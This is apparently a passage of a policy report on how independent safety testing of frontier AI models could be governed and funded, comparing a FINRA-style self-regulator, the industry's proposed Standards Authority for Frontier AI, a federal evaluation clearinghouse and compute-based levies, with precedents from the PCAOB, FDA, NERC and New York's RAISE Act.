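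Thomas would have the developers elect their governors, as brokers do, once membership passed a set number. FINRA has thousands of members, but an AI body would start with a handful. Thomas would admit any developer with a model trained with at least 10^26 floating-point operations (individual calculations), and few models on the market meet that threshold. If six developers elected four governors by simple majority, any four that voted together could fill every seat. Some developers also have financial ties to each other, such as Google's investment in Anthropic. Elections would therefore add little protection for some years, and the independent governors would have to provide nearly all of it.

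Thomas expects that an SRO left alone would write one set of rules that satisfied the statute and then stop. The supervising agency in his proposal could order the SRO to propose a rule on a given subject by a deadline, and could write the rule itself if the SRO's response was inadequate. The agency would also approve the budget, set the membership threshold, punish violations directly and discipline the SRO for failing to punish them.

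For this job Thomas would turn the part of CAISI that tests frontier models into a full regulator within the Commerce Department. The SEC has the most experience with SROs but cannot assess whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon. Google leaves the choice open and names the Commerce, Treasury and Energy departments as candidates.

### From a federal plan to a private one

The companies disagreed at the start of the summer. In *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026), published on 3 June, OpenAI asked the government to make CAISI its main institution for frontier AI safety. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration that could block unsafe models. After Hassabis published his essay, OpenAI's Sam Altman, Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Elon Musk praised it.

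Three days after the essay, Bloomberg reported a similar plan inside the government, according to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy's *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a proposal for an independent AI regulator that would report to the SEC. The White House chief of staff was reviewing the proposal and President Trump had not yet seen it, according to *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), the Bloomberg story as carried by Claims Journal. It was unclear how the regulator would be funded or what tests it would require.

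The plan went no further than a draft executive order. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the draft failed to win enough support within the administration. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia had opposed the idea, and Zuckerberg reportedly advised Trump against it, according to *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026).

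Google, OpenAI and Anthropic carried on without the government. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* revealed their talks in mid-September, and OpenAI confirmed two days later that it was working with the other two companies. On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they planned a body without government oversight and hoped to launch it by the end of the year or in early 2027. Its provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA).

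Much of the public detail comes from Chinese summaries of that report. According to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, the White House had told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government became more involved. SAFA would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting safety incidents, spell out how developers should carry out their earlier voluntary commitments, and set qualifications for auditors.

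Whether SAFA would test models itself is undecided. Some members of the working group doubt that CAISI has the resources for increasingly complex tests and want tests beyond CAISI's, but they have not settled how the two bodies would divide the work.

SAFA's membership is also unsettled. The planners do not expect Meta or most developers of open models to be in the first round of evaluations, though SAFA's standards could apply to them once their models were capable enough. SAFA would set the benchmarks for deciding which models need evaluation, which would give its three founders a say in when a competitor comes under its rules. Some people in the industry fear that SAFA will become a barrier to entry. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, had already accused the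 leading American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety.

The working group has discussed well-known people as possible leaders, including former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice. 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026) reports that the companies have approached Sriram Krishnan, a former White House adviser on AI, about becoming chief executive. Beth Barnes, who founded and runs METR, is on the list of possible scientific advisers, although the group has not formally approached everyone it has discussed. If Barnes accepted, the head of a leading testing organization would advise the body that decides which auditors are qualified.

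By early December SAFA did not seem to have announced a launch, a chief executive or a budget. Its three founders had signed the White House accord and then, in December, voluntarily pledged to hire auditors by the end of the month. They will probably sign those contracts before any SAFA qualifications exist, and a company that has just chosen an auditor has a reason to prefer qualifications that its auditor already meets.

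The accord has also given the administration bodies of its own. Stan reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the task force that agreed the deadlines with the companies. Clayton supervised FINRA when he chaired the SEC from 2017 to 2020. Trump also plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Neither appears to be a step back towards the SRO.

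### How the designs assign the four decisions

The three designs share the FINRA label but allocate the main decisions differently.

| Decision | Thomas's supervised SRO | Google's FARO | SAFA, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Industry, through a compulsory charge within limits set by law | Industry pays for the FARO; each developer hires its own auditor | Not public |
| Who chooses the tester | The SRO, which uses its own staff | The developer | Undecided; SAFA would set auditors' qualifications |
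| Who decides what is tested | The SRO, under rules the supervisor approves | At first the developer, through its own safety framework; later the FARO | SAFA, through its standards |
| Who controls access and publication | The SRO controls access; rules on publication are open | Auditors see set documents and report in confidence to the FARO | The developer, unless it agrees otherwise by contract |

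The difference is clearest when a developer resists testing. Suppose Developer A is a month from release and gives the tester only ordinary customer access. Under Thomas's design, A could not lawfully release the model until the model passed, so every week of delay would cost A money and give it a strong reason to cooperate. SAFA could object, or perhaps expel A, but A could still release the model. Stan notes that nobody has set out what enforcement powers SAFA would have.

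An unsupervised body also lacks the threat that Thomas relies on to keep an SRO working. If SAFA wrote weak standards and stopped there, no agency could order it to write better ones. Fear that Congress might legislate could push the founders to maintain adequate standards for a while, but that threat is much vaguer than a deadline from a supervisor that could write the rule itself.

SAFA's advantage is that three companies can set it up in months, while Thomas's full design needs an act of Congress. For a quicker start, he suggests that the president could use the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the government powers over industry for national defence, to sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers. The resulting body would submit testing guidelines to CAISI for approval, and federal agencies would buy only from developers that followed them. A large government contract would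 then give a developer some reason to comply, even without a statute.

None of the designs guarantees that the public would learn the results. Google would keep audit reports confidential, and Thomas does not say whether the SRO would publish its findings. If developers fund a body that tests their models in private, outsiders cannot easily tell whether it is strict.

### Whether the Constitution allows it

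A body with no public power, such as SAFA, raises few constitutional problems. A supervised SRO could keep a company's product off the market, so the rules on who may exercise the government's authority would apply.

The Washington Legal Foundation, a law firm and think tank that favours free markets, raises the most sweeping objection. In *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, Zac Morgan (2026) argues that FINRA itself is unconstitutional. The Appointments Clause requires people who wield significant executive power to take office in a prescribed way, in most important cases through nomination by the president and confirmation by the Senate. FINRA's staff examine firms and enforce federal law, but none of them took office that way. The foundation made this argument in a brief in *Kielczewski v. SEC*. If the argument is correct, an AI version of FINRA would be unconstitutional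 for the same reason.

That brief is one side's argument, not a ruling, and FINRA continues to operate. One natural reply is that the SEC oversees FINRA's staff. Morgan himself notes that the SEC can approve, edit or veto FINRA's rules, and it also hears appeals from firms that FINRA has punished. This oversight answers the objection better for rules than for investigations, which FINRA's staff can begin and pursue without asking the SEC.

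If the courts sided with Morgan, Congress could let the supervising agency appoint the board, as the SEC already does for the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of listed companies. But the president could then influence the board through the agency, and the body Thomas proposes would lose its independence from the White House, which he considers one of its main advantages. Greater independence would also make the body more vulnerable in court, because Morgan objects to keeping executive power out of the president's reach.

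A narrower rule, the private nondelegation doctrine, bars Congress from giving private parties coercive public power without government supervision. Thomas accepts the doctrine and tries to satisfy it by requiring the supervisor to approve every SRO rule before it takes effect and by letting the supervisor enforce the law directly. The example of horse racing suggests that adding this kind of oversight can work. In 2022 a federal appeals court found the sport's new self-regulator unconstitutional because the Federal Trade Commission could not change the self-regulator's rules. Congress gave the commission that power within weeks, but litigation over the self-regulator's other powers continued.

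The doctrine could still delay an SRO's decision to block a model. In *Alpine Securities Corp. v. FINRA*, a federal appeals court concluded early in the case that FINRA probably could not expel a firm through a fast-track process before the SEC reviewed the decision. Blocking a frontier model could be as serious for its developer as expulsion is for a securities firm. A court might therefore require the supervisor to review the SRO's decision before it took effect, and the review could easily last longer than the 30 days Hassabis allows for testing. The Cato Institute suggests that Congress set deadlines for such reviews and decide in advance whether a developer may release the model with temporary safeguards during an appeal.

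Cato bases its larger argument on the history of securities regulation. When Congress set up the modern system in 1934, it intended the stock exchanges to lead and the SEC to step in rarely. William O. Douglas, an early SEC chairman, said the government would keep "the shotgun, so to speak, behind the door". Congress extended the approach to trading outside the exchanges, which produced FINRA's predecessor. But self-regulation left gaps, and in 1975 Congress gave the SEC much more power to change SROs' rules, review their disciplinary decisions and enforce the law itself. Cato expects an AI body to come under increasing government control too, with the approvals and delays that self-regulation was meant to avoid.

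The history is less damaging than it looks. The change took 41 years, Cato concedes that some of it was justified, and Hassabis expects AI to match the full range of human cognitive abilities within a few years. The supervisor Thomas proposes would also begin with powers at least as wide as those the SEC gained in 1975, so they would have little room to grow. He would limit its edits to the subjects in the statute and let courts review them. Starting with such wide powers would slow rulemaking, since every rule would need approval from the first day.

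These procedures would be hardest to apply to held-out tests. Binding rules are usually published for comment, but a developer could train its model on a published test. The supervisor might avoid this by approving the subjects, the pass marks and the method for writing questions while the SRO kept the questions secret. A developer that failed would want to see the questions for its appeal. A court could examine them in confidence, but if the developer's engineers saw them too, the SRO would have to write new ones.

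Cato would split the work among several private bodies, each under an existing agency. A cybersecurity body might answer to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and a biology body to the Department of Health and Human Services. CAISI would set minimum standards for all of them. An agency would either decide whether to block a release or review the body's decision before it took effect. This arrangement is easier to defend in court, and each agency would understand its subject. But the bodies would compete for the same few testers, and no existing agency is clearly responsible for a model that evades its operators' control.

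## Fees collected by a public body, with testers assigned neutrally

Developers still have seats on the board that oversees testing in an SRO, even when independent members hold the majority. A public body could instead collect fees from the industry and assign a tester to each model. Developers would still bear much of the cost, but they would have no say in which tester was paid.

### The clearinghouse proposal

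The most direct plan of this kind is *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), a Federation of American Scientists policy memo by Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh. They propose a federal clearinghouse that would oversee AI auditing firms, accredit those that meet minimum standards, and assign an auditor to each audit. Developers could opt in to a fee that finances the accredited auditors. They also want the money to help new auditing firms enter the market.

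AI has been compared with cars, toys, aircraft and medicines, where buyers don't have to take the maker's word for safety. The car example is weaker than it looks, because American carmakers certify their own compliance with federal safety standards, and independent crash tests are done in addition. But the way many of those tests are funded is a useful precedent, because car insurers pay for them and lose money if a dangerous car gets a good score.

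Garcia and Siegel Singh, like Thomas, start from the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*. They also cite *Loper Bright*, the 2024 ruling that ended judges' deference to agencies' readings of unclear laws. They expect both decisions to weaken direct technical oversight by independent agencies, so they would have private firms do the testing and the government oversee those firms. Thomas would put a private board in charge to limit White House influence. A federal clearinghouse would be less insulated from that influence. An administration that wanted to punish one developer could press the clearinghouse to assign it the harshest auditor, and the export controls that the Commerce Department imposed on Anthropic in June show that this risk is plausible. A published rule for assigning auditors, such as a lottery, would make such pressure harder to apply and easier to notice.

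Suppose Developer A needs a test for biological risks. It would file a request with the clearinghouse instead of hiring an auditor itself. Perhaps four of the 12 accredited auditors can run this kind of test. One of them worked for A last year and another is busy, so the clearinghouse draws lots between the remaining two.

The main benefit of neutral assignment is that a developer can no longer shop around for a lenient tester. Random assignment was also part of an experiment that made pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat report more truthfully. But it helps less when there are only two testing firms, because both will expect to test the developer again and the developer can prepare for either. The plan therefore depends on new auditors entering the market, and accreditation could discourage them if its minimum standards required a track record that only the existing firms have.

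As with a common fund, A would still control access unless a contract or a law set the terms.

### Why a developer would opt in

Companies must by law pay a levy, whether or not they want what it pays for. Developers can decline to pay an opt-in fee, so the clearinghouse has to offer them something worth both the money and the loss of control over who examines them.

Joining could give a developer credibility. A bank or hospital choosing between two models, or an insurer setting a premium, has more reason to trust an audit if the developer did not pick the auditor. Legal certainty could be a greater benefit. Illinois will require compliance audits from 2028, and a developer might gladly join if the state agreed that a clearinghouse audit met the requirement. Congress could also limit the liability of developers that pass, or favour members in federal purchasing, as Thomas suggests for the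 voluntary version of his SRO. All of these inducements make the fee less voluntary.

Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as converging on independent verification, which makes it more plausible that they would join such a scheme. But it is much easier for a developer to accept outside testing of its models than to give up choosing the tester.

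The terms of membership would matter as much as the benefits. Developers that could opt in one model at a time would submit the models they expected to pass. If they could also leave at will, the clearinghouse might lose a large part of its income when a developer quit over one bad report, and it could not responsibly hire staff for more than a year ahead. A sensible contract would cover all of a developer's frontier models for several years. The Frontier Model Forum already asks new members for three years of financial support, so developers would probably accept a commitment of that length. It would be harder to deal with developers that refuse to join, a problem that a levy avoids.

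### A charge on computing power

Thomas proposes funding his SRO through a compulsory charge on compute providers, the companies that supply the computing power used to train and run AI models. The providers would pass the cost on to their customers. Congress would set the SRO's minimum and maximum budgets as percentages of spending on compute.

If providers sell $400 billion of computing power a year and the SRO needs $200 million, the charge is 0.05%, or five cents on every $100. A developer that spends $20 billion on compute then pays $10 million, which is 5% of the SRO's budget. This small share is much of the charge's appeal to Thomas, who argues that spreading the cost over every customer "dilutes any single developer's funding leverage". The charge also raises money when foreign and open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) run on American infrastructure, even though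 their developers might never join a voluntary fund.

If Congress set the limits at 0.03% and 0.08%, the same spending would allow a budget between $120 million and $320 million. The minimum would prevent a hostile supervisor from underfunding the SRO, and the maximum would keep the SRO from growing unchecked. But both limits would move with compute spending. If that spending doubled in two years, the minimum would double too, even if the SRO could not find enough testers to spend the money on.

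The charge would be difficult to apply in some cases. Google trains its models in its own data centres, so the law would have to set a price for computing power that a company supplies to itself. The charge would not cover models trained and run abroad. Someone would also have to distinguish AI computing from other computing, or a retailer would pay towards frontier model testing when it runs its payroll system. At five cents per $100, that would hardly be unfair, and a broad definition might be better than years of argument over a narrow one.

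In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a charge of this type against a constitutional challenge by six votes to three. American telephone carriers pay a share of their interstate and international revenue into the Universal Service Fund, which subsidises connections for rural areas, poor households, schools and libraries. A private company administers the fund under the Federal Communications Commission. The Court held that Congress did not have to set a numerical limit on the charge, so Thomas's percentages go further than the Court required.

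### Three fees already in use

Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) after the Enron and WorldCom scandals to inspect the firms that audit public companies. Section 109 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act allows it to collect a yearly fee from public companies and broker-dealers (Thomson Reuters, *PCAOB slashes 2026 budget*). Broker-dealers are included because the Dodd-Frank Act gave the PCAOB explicit authority over their auditors (SEC, *Order Approving Public Company Accounting Oversight Board Budget*, 2026).

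*SEC Approves PCAOB's 2026 Budget With Major Cuts to Spending* (Ho, 2026) reports that the fee for 2026 is $306 million, of which public companies owe $280.3 million and broker-dealers $25.7 million. The companies split their share by stock-market value, and the smallest are exempt. A company with 1% of the paying companies' combined value would owe about $2.8 million. Broker-dealers split their share by a measure of their capital.

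Payers cannot choose or refuse their regulator's inspectors. But the PCAOB's fee pays only for checking the auditors, and each public company still hires and pays its own audit firm. The PCAOB is therefore a precedent for the clearinghouse's fee and its oversight of auditors, but not for neutral assignment, the most original part of the plan.

It also shows how far a public supervisor can cut the funding of a body that doesn't depend on taxes. In January 2026 the SEC approved a fee 18.4% lower than the year before and cut the pay of the PCAOB's chair by 52% and of its other members by 42% (CFO Dive, 2026). The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, said that the fee "functions as a tax" (King & Spalding, *Auditor Liability Bulletin*, 2026). The PCAOB has since approved a still smaller budget of $350 million for 2027 (Umesh, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*, 2026). Those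 cuts may have been reasonable, but a new government could make similar ones to an AI tester for worse reasons, which is a good argument for the minimum in Thomas's plan.

The PCAOB's accounts are a better guide to the cost of a permanent oversight body than a start-up's. It planned to spend $362.1 million in 2026 and end the year with 817 staff, or about $443,000 in total spending per employee. AVERI's plans came to about $460,000 per employee.

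Until 1992, taxpayers paid for nearly all drug reviews at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The Prescription Drug User Fee Act then let the agency charge drug companies, provided that Congress kept up its own contribution. Companies now pay two fees, which in the 2026 financial year were about $4.7 million for an application with clinical data and about $442,000 a year for each approved prescription product on the market. The FDA sets the fees to raise roughly $1.5 billion, 20% from applications and 80% from the yearly product fees. A small company can usually get a waiver for its first application.

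In return, the FDA promises to meet deadlines, currently ten months for most standard applications and six for urgent ones (for new kinds of drug, the clock starts after a 60-day filing period). The median approval time for a standard drug fell from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 months in 2001, according to the Government Accountability Office. Reviews were already getting faster, so the fees don't explain the whole drop. Ernst Berndt and colleagues estimated in 2005 that the fees sped up approvals beyond the existing trend, and found no clear change in the share of drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons. In 2003, Daniel Carpenter and colleagues had found that the number of FDA reviewers mattered most, regardless of who paid them. This suggests that a fee on AI developers could speed up testing, but only if there are testers to hire.

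Critics say that the fees give drug companies too much influence over the FDA. Fees pay for about two thirds of the agency's work on human drugs, and the law authorizing them expires every five years. Before each renewal, the FDA negotiates its deadlines and other commitments with the industry's trade associations. A company pays the application fee whether or not the FDA approves its drug, and it has no say in who reviews it, so the fee gives it little influence over the decision. Companies have more influence collectively, over the rules and especially the deadlines.

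Carpenter and two colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely than others to have serious safety problems later. FDA staff disputed the data, and Carpenter's team held to its conclusion after making corrections. Causation is hard to establish, because difficult applications may take longer and carry more risk. But a tester with 30 days to examine a frontier model would face the same deadline pressure over a much shorter period. A fee agreement for AI should let the tester pause the deadline if the developer provides access late.

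The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes and enforces reliability standards for the power grid. It is a private self-regulatory organization, but its fees are compulsory and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approves its budget every year. NERC divides its costs among the companies that supply electricity to final users, in proportion to each company's "net energy for load", which is roughly the power its customers consume plus losses on the lines.

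NERC's own budget has passed $100 million a year, and the six regional bodies that carry out much of the inspection recover their costs through the same charge. Spread over the more than four trillion kilowatt-hours that the United States and Canada use in a year, $100 million comes to about two thousandths of a cent per kilowatt-hour, or some 20 cents a year for a household that uses 10,000 kilowatt-hours. Few customers can have noticed. This is the closest working model for Thomas's charge, since it falls on a measurable input and reaches everyone who uses it. Electricity is easier to charge for, though, because suppliers already meter it and a kilowatt-hour is the same everywhere, while an hour on one AI chip can do as much computing as many hours on another.

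### What to charge for

A levy on developers could be based on capital spending, revenue, computing power or the number of models tested. Each basis would cover different companies and change their behaviour in different ways.

| Basis of the charge | Whom it catches | How to avoid it | What it discourages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital spending on AI | Developers that own data centres | Rent computers, or label the spending as general | Building data centres |
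| Revenue from AI | Developers with paying customers | Bundle AI into other products, or book sales abroad | Earning money from AI directly |
| Compute used | Anyone who trains or runs large models, whether they own or rent | Move the work abroad, or under-report it | Large training runs, and safety work that needs a lot of compute |
| Each model tested | Developers that submit models | Submit fewer models, or call a new model an update | Testing |

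At the rates under discussion, most of the effects in the last column would be tiny. A developer that plans to spend $50 billion on data centres will not cancel one to avoid a charge of 0.05%, the rate Koivula and Tlaie suggest for their voluntary fund. Avoidance is a bigger concern, because changing its accounting costs a developer much less than changing its plans.

The Universal Service Fund shows how a fee can rise when the revenue it is charged on shrinks. The fund's charge applies to interstate and international telephone revenue, but Americans have moved much of their communication to internet services that it does not cover. To keep the fund supplied, the rate has risen from about 7% in 2001 to more than 30%. The rate of a charge on AI subscriptions could rise for the same reason if developers came to earn most of their money from advertising, or from robots and medicines that their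 models had helped to design.

A fee per test is different because it can be large relative to the stakes of the decision it affects. The FDA can charge $4.7 million for an application because no company may sell a new drug without one. A frontier developer in a voluntary scheme can skip the test. It could also hold back the intermediate versions that testers would most like to see early, because each would cost another fee. Thomas would use such fees more narrowly, testing open-weight models at public expense and charging for a second round only if a model fails the first. This would give submitters a reason to fix problems beforehand while keeping the first test free.

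### Three developers and a $200 million budget

Suppose a public body needs $200 million a year, enough for about 450 staff at the PCAOB's average cost per employee, and only three developers, called Owner, Renter and Newcomer here, have to pay. Owner is a large technology company with its own data centres. Renter makes the most popular models and rents nearly all its computers. Newcomer is small, owns no data centres and releases models often.

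| | Owner | Renter | Newcomer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital spending on AI | $95 billion | $5 billion | $0 |
| Revenue from AI | $27 billion | $50 billion | $3 billion |
| Share of compute used | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| Models tested | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| **Bill based on capital spending** | $190 million | $10 million | $0 |
| **Bill based on AI revenue** | $67.5 million | $125 million | $7.5 million |
| **Bill based on compute used** | $100 million | $80 million | $20 million |
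| **Bill per model tested** | $40 million | $100 million | $60 million |

If fees are based on capital spending, Renter pays 0.02% of its AI revenue, although it has the most customers and submits half the models. Newcomer pays nothing. Much of Owner's capital spending may go on the data centres it rents to Renter. Owner could recover part of its fee through the rent, but only if their contract allowed it.

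Basing the fee on revenue reverses which company pays more, and the result depends heavily on how the law defines revenue. If Owner also earns $323 billion from advertising and shopping and the law counts all of it, Owner's bill rises from $67.5 million to about $174 million and Renter's falls to $25 million. Owner would then have good reason to argue that almost none of its advertising business is AI, and Renter would have good reason to argue the opposite.

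The fee per test is hardest on Newcomer, which pays $60 million, or 2% of its AI revenue, while Owner pays 0.15%. If Newcomer submits one model instead of three, the $200 million is spread over eight models at $25 million each. Newcomer then saves $35 million, the other two companies pay $35 million more between them, and two models go untested.

Basing the levy on compute used gives the least strange result. It covers developers that rent compute as well as those that own it, and it roughly tracks the scale of the models that need testing. A workable levy might raise most of its money from a yearly charge on compute, exempt the compute that developers spend on safety tests, and reserve per-test fees for repeat tests. Thomas's version would also charge every other compute customer, which would shrink the three developers' bills. The developers would lose little, and the testers would depend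 on them less.

### Levies on AI so far

New York appears to have the first enacted levy on frontier developers. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 operations. The state's Department of Financial Services will charge these developers "pro rata shares" of the full cost of administering the law. They may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying their share. If a developer pays late, the office in charge may, after a hearing, impose a penalty equal to the amount owed.

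The charge was a late addition. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) notes that it appears neither in earlier versions of the bill nor in California's similar law. The bill originally required outside audits, but legislators removed that requirement before passing it. The money will pay officials to receive incident reports and developers' summaries of their own risk assessments, not to test models. Developers don't have to use third-party evaluators in those assessments, but they must disclose how far any took part.

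The act does not define "pro rata". The same department already divides the cost of regulating insurers among them pro rata, in proportion to their premiums, under a provision reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Assessments to defray operating expenses of the department*. It also proposed billing cryptocurrency firms according to their size, according to Blockworks' *NY Wants Crypto Startups To Pay 5 Times Per Year for BitLicense*. A share based on size is therefore likely for AI as well, though size could mean revenue, users or computing power.

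The sums will be small at first. The new office announced its first full-time hire only in September (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*), and it has opened registration ahead of the January deadline (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*). Ten staff at the PCAOB's average cost would cost $4.4 million a year, or about $740,000 for each of six developers paying equal shares. The levy matters more as a legal template than for the money it raises, because a later amendment could add testing to the office's duties and the means of paying for it would already exist.

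The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares New York's law with those of the other two states with frontier AI laws. California has no charge like New York's, and Illinois will have developers hire their auditors directly. In Congress, the bipartisan FRONTIER Act would license independent organisations to verify developers' safety frameworks. A commentary in Fortune (2026) praises the bill for creating a market for verification. Such a market sounds closer to direct contracts than to a levy.

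Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do it, and it can require the developer to give access. The act does not charge developers for these evaluations. In November 2025, the Commission proposed a testing fee as part of its "digital omnibus" of amendments, but only for high-risk AI systems that need an outside assessment before sale, such as some that identify people by their faces. The fee would not have applied to frontier models as such.

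The EU's Digital Services Act is a closer guide to a possible European levy. It charges the largest online platforms for their own supervision, up to 0.05% of their worldwide net income. Platforms that make a loss pay nothing, and the same rule would exempt any unprofitable frontier developer. In September 2025 an EU court annulled the fees charged to Meta and TikTok because the Commission had used the wrong kind of legal act to set its method of counting users. New York's use of "pro rata" without a definition may lead to a similar dispute.

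Britain is further behind on both powers and money. It has no legislative framework for frontier AI safety, and its AI Security Institute depends on voluntary cooperation, according to *Guardrails for growth* (House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026). The committee lists ten gaps, including the lack of statutory access to models and of independent verification. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that in October the government proposed a clause giving it broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. The clause is part of a cybersecurity bill that already lets regulators recover their costs from the companies they supervise. Extending cost recovery to AI developers would be a fairly small change, but the AI Security Institute is not a regulator and taxpayers currently fund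 it.

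## The case against a common industry fund

Most critics of pooling agree with its supporters that a developer should not control the organisation that tests its models, but they disagree about the remedy. Some would keep industry money out of part of the work. Others would give the job to the government, insurers or competing licensed firms. Some think a direct contract is good enough if its terms are strict.

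### Separate money for standards, tools and tests

The fund that Koivula and Tlaie propose would approve testing methods, choose the testers and pay them. Nguyen and colleagues think that one pot of industry money should not cover all of this. They would separate three functions, each with its own finances:

- **Safety specifications** define what "safe" and "tested" mean. Only neutral money from outside the industry should pay for them.
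- **Infrastructure** is the shared equipment that makes different testers' results comparable. Developers should pay for this, perhaps through an engineering body such as MLCommons.
- **Evaluation** is the testing of actual models, which institutions with a record of public-interest work should carry out. One possible pairing is RAND, which has decades of experience with classified research, and the Center for Democracy & Technology, which works on civil rights. Together they would coordinate the evaluators that already exist in governments, nonprofits and universities.

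Suppose a model fails the specification for biological risk if it doubles a novice's chance of completing a dangerous laboratory procedure. A standards body that depends on developers' money might set the threshold at tripling instead. Honest and skilled testers could then pass a dangerous model because the standard they had to apply was too weak. Making the testers independent would not fix this, which is the best argument for separating standard-setting from industry funding.

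Adding public members to the board may not answer this objection either. In a *Lawfare Daily* discussion of the plan (Klonick, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), Duffy said that FINRA's design assumes public and industry governors have different interests. But a public governor from a state that relies on an industry may well side with that industry.

The proposal is less clear about who would pay for evaluation. It calls for developers to commit money for several years and to give access to their models, including internal ones, so that they cannot quietly withdraw either. This probably means that developers would pay for much of the testing too. If so, Nguyen and colleagues object to pooled industry money mainly when it pays for specifications, and they disagree with supporters of a common fund less than it first appears.

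MLCommons already runs on pooled money, mainly membership fees. It is a non-profit consortium best known for benchmarks that compare the speed of AI hardware, and its members include Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. In December 2024 it released AILuminate, which scores chatbots on a dozen kinds of hazard. MLCommons keeps many of the prompts secret.

Member funding works well for measuring speed, since everyone agrees that faster is better and rivals check each other's results. Safety tools are harder to separate from safety standards, because a question bank largely determines what a tester can find. Tabassi said on the podcast that evaluators have to build the ruler and use it at the same time. Developers that pay for the question bank and help write it will know much about its contents and could train their models to pass.

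Defenders of pooling can accept most of this. A common fund could take its specifications from CAISI or another public body and spend its money only on tools and tests. Writing specifications is also fairly cheap. Thirty specialists at about $450,000 each, roughly what AVERI and the PCAOB spend per employee, would cost about $13.5 million a year.

Neutral money is harder to find. Jaan Tallinn, one of the philanthropists behind the AI Safety Fund, was an early investor in Anthropic. Nguyen and colleagues want "no dollar generated by an AI company" to influence the standards, which, read strictly, would also rule out a levy on developers. General tax revenue is the most neutral source that remains.

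### Testing by the government

If taxpayers fund the standards, the government could run the tests too. A public agency can compel access to a model, draw on classified intelligence about threats and stop a release, and it has no member firms to please. In a September 2026 paper for the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, former Treasury official Graham Steele argued that self-regulation can only supplement public oversight.

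Dario Amodei's proposal for an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration is the best-known version from inside the industry. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) contrasts it with Hassabis's plan, which would start as voluntary, while Amodei's agency could block a release from its first day.

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the framework that accompanied Amodei's June essay, leaves most of the testing to private organizations. Developers would test their own models, publish summaries and engage at least one qualified independent evaluator to publish a review of that work. The government could then block or deter a dangerous deployment, with penalties that rise with a company's worldwide revenue and with repeated violations. Government and industry would together set standards for evaluators and ensure they had funding and access. Amodei therefore wants the government to decide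 largely on evidence from private testing, and his framework would allow a common fund to pay for some of that testing.

The FAA similarly lets aircraft manufacturers' employees do much of the certification work on its behalf, although a commentary in Fortune argues that Boeing is not the only one to decide whether its planes are ready to fly. Boeing employees did this work for the 737 MAX, and two of those aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Congress then tightened the FAA's control over the people it delegates to. The power to block releases is of little use to an agency that cannot check the evidence it receives.

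Defenders of pooling reply that the US government lacks the staff to do this checking. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes CAISI as under-resourced and notes that Chris Fall and Paul Christiano recently left. Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, said on the podcast that the current federal testing process covers only cybersecurity, and that the administration has no process for a sudden biological threat. A common fund could pay higher salaries and start sooner.

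That reply is about the American government as it is now. Britain's AI Security Institute already tests frontier models with public money, and Congress could pay for something similar through a levy on the industry. Steele's point is also compatible with a common fund that supplies test results to a public agency. It is a much stronger objection to a body like SAFA if no agency has the power to overrule that body.

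Foreign governments are a further problem for both sides. Nguyen and colleagues expect the EU, the UK, South Korea and Japan to be reluctant to accept an American industry-funded body as a judge of international standards. They might be nearly as reluctant to defer to the US Commerce Department.

### Insurers with their own money at risk

The Institute for Law and AI (LawAI), a think tank, has published the case for giving insurers the job. Its main statement is AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, which objects to verifiers that developers select and pay. With a related post from LawAI, the argument runs roughly as follows:

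1. A verifier that a developer chooses and pays has a financial reason to be lenient.
2. An insurer also takes the developer's money, but it has to pay out if the developer causes harm that the policy covers. Its own capital is behind its judgement of the risk.
3. The law makes liability insurance compulsory, so that a developer cannot avoid the insurer's scrutiny by going without cover.
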